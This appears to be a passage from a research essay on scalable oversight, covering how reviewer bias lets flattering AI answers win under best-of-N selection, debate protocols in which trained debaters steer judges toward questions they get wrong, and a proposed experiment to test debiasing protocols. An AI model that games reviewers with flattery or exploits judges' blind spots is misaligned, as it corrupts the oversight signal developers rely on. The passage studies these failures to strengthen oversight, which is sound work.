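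A protocol that catches nine flattering answers in ten could look like a success in a trial and still fail in training. Developers sometimes have a system write N answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues show that when N is large, a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can dominate the answers kept, even if flattering answers do worse on average. Suppose half of a system's answers are sound and always score 60. The other half are flattering. Nine in ten of those are caught and score 50, while one in ten is missed and scores 90, for an average of 54. Keeping the better of two answers lowers the share of flattering ones from 50% to 30%, but keeping the best of 50 raises it to 92%.

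In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect the same problem when AI systems do safety research. If training rewards research that looks right to reviewers, most of the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. For tasks with no clear standard of success, Bowkis and colleagues doubt that selecting and training judges will be enough.

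### Whether judgments need only be adequate

Oversight may not need unbiased judges. Irving and Askell point out that developers can decline to train systems on questions that people judge badly, and that a system can often safely wait when it is unsure. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, makes this idea more precise. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones.

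In the proposed debate, one system, Alice, argues that a claim is true and another, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may overrule the human judge's answers on at most a fraction ε of questions. If Alice still wins, her argument did not depend on any set of answers small enough that all of them could be wrong. One reader objected that Bob could use all of his overrules on the few questions that matter to the claim, which would defeat almost any argument.

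The error rate also depends on which questions people receive, as the post notes. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions. If trained debaters learn to draw half of their questions from that 1%, people will be wrong at least half the time. A protocol that lowers the error rate on ordinary questions may therefore do little for the questions debaters choose. But developers can see which questions those are, and can estimate the error rate on them by giving some to larger teams with more time and expertise. This works only where such teams can find the right answer.

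Adequacy is thus a reasonable goal, but it still requires measuring bias on the questions that arise in training and deciding beforehand how much error the training method can tolerate.

### Changing the task instead of the judge

An organisation can also make its reviewers' task easier instead of trying to change how they think. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) distinguishes debiasing, which works on the decision maker's thinking, from choice architecture, which changes how the problem is presented. It reviews 100 experiments: 32 on debiasing, 62 on choice architecture and six on both combined. None directly compared the two approaches. The debiasing studies were smaller, with an average of 232 participants against 2,254 for choice architecture, and less often took place outside a laboratory.

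A study of American football betting suggests that changing the question can remove a bias that persists despite knowledge and experience. Bookmakers give the weaker team a head start in points, called the spread, and bettors predict which team will win after adding it. Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive biases in choice versus estimation*, had fans bet more than $20,000 over a season. The fans chose the favourites too often, even when they knew that the spreads put favourites at a disadvantage, and the bias grew as the season went on. When fans instead estimated how many points a team would win by, their predictions showed no bias.

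Reviewers of AI output could similarly mark each factual claim as right or wrong instead of saying which answer is better. This would make fluent writing less likely to sway them, although someone would still have to decide how much each mistake matters. Bowkis and colleagues likewise favour splitting a hard task into easier parts, but warn that some parts will still require difficult judgments. A protocol could also give reviewers evidence without a verdict. According to Shi and colleagues, raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's conclusion.

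Developers can even correct for bias after collecting the judgments. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate the probability D that a bias had influenced each choice, and gave the choice a weight of

1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

θ is the probability at which the weight is one half, and k sets how sharply the weight falls as D rises. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a D of 0.2 has a weight of 0.95 and one with a D of 0.8 has a weight of 0.05. An answer that avoids the bias on a tricky question keeps nearly full weight, because D depends on the answer as well as the question. The method made models less likely to prefer biased answers, but the researchers had simulated the biased choices from textbook problems with known solutions. The method needs a model that can recognise the bias, and it would miss a bias that people and the model share.

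### A test that could settle the question

The test needs questions whose answers the researchers know and the reviewers do not, with wrong answers that sound plausible. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that a specialist can check but a layperson cannot, or research problems solved after the AI system's training data ended. Shi and colleagues accepted only tasks whose answer keys were at least 90% accurate and on which a model scored below 70%, so that there were enough AI errors to catch.

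Researchers would assign reviewers at random to five groups, all of which give a first rating and then do different work.

| Group | Task after the first rating | What comparing it with the protocol shows |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | List and check objections | – |
| Usual practice | None | Whether the protocol improves on current practice |
| Second look | Reread the answer and sources for an equal time | Whether the prescribed thoughts add anything to time |
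| Supporting reasons | List and check reasons why the answer is right | Whether it matters that the reasons are objections |
| Changed task | Mark each factual claim as right or wrong | Whether a different question works better |

The results must separate answers on which the first judgment was wrong from those on which it was right, because overall accuracy can hide a serious loss. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters' overall accuracy barely changed when they had the model's three candidates (62.5% without them and 61.7% with them), because they became 7 points more accurate where the model was right and 16 points less accurate where it was wrong. That loss matters more than the gain to an overseer whose job is to catch errors.

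Such a test would need about 590 independent judgments of faulty answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 37% to 45% in the share of faulty answers that reviewers catch. If each reviewer judged 20 faulty answers, and judgments by the same reviewer had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, each group would need about 86 reviewers. The faulty answers should also cover many topics, so that the result does not depend on a few unusual questions.

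The test should include some topics absent from any training or practice, because the evidence that debiasing skills transfer to disguised problems rests on a single field study. Reviewers should be retested at least three months later, during normal work. After thousands of answers, they may fill in the form without thinking. UK AISI notes a related problem, that people who audit AI systems may find it hard to stay alert when nearly all the output they see is fine. A test in which half the answers are faulty would miss this. At one faulty answer in 50, however, each group would have to judge about 30,000 answers to see even 590 faulty ones, so researchers might test realistic rates only with the most promising versions.

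Finally, researchers should train a model on each group's judgments and have specialists check its outputs. Only this part of the test shows whether the remaining bias is small enough, because a protocol can do well on ordinary answers and fail on the ones that training selects. The comparison between groups may also apply to future AI systems, because, as Irving and Askell argue, a finding that one procedure is reliably better than another is more likely to hold for them than a finding that a procedure is 90% accurate.
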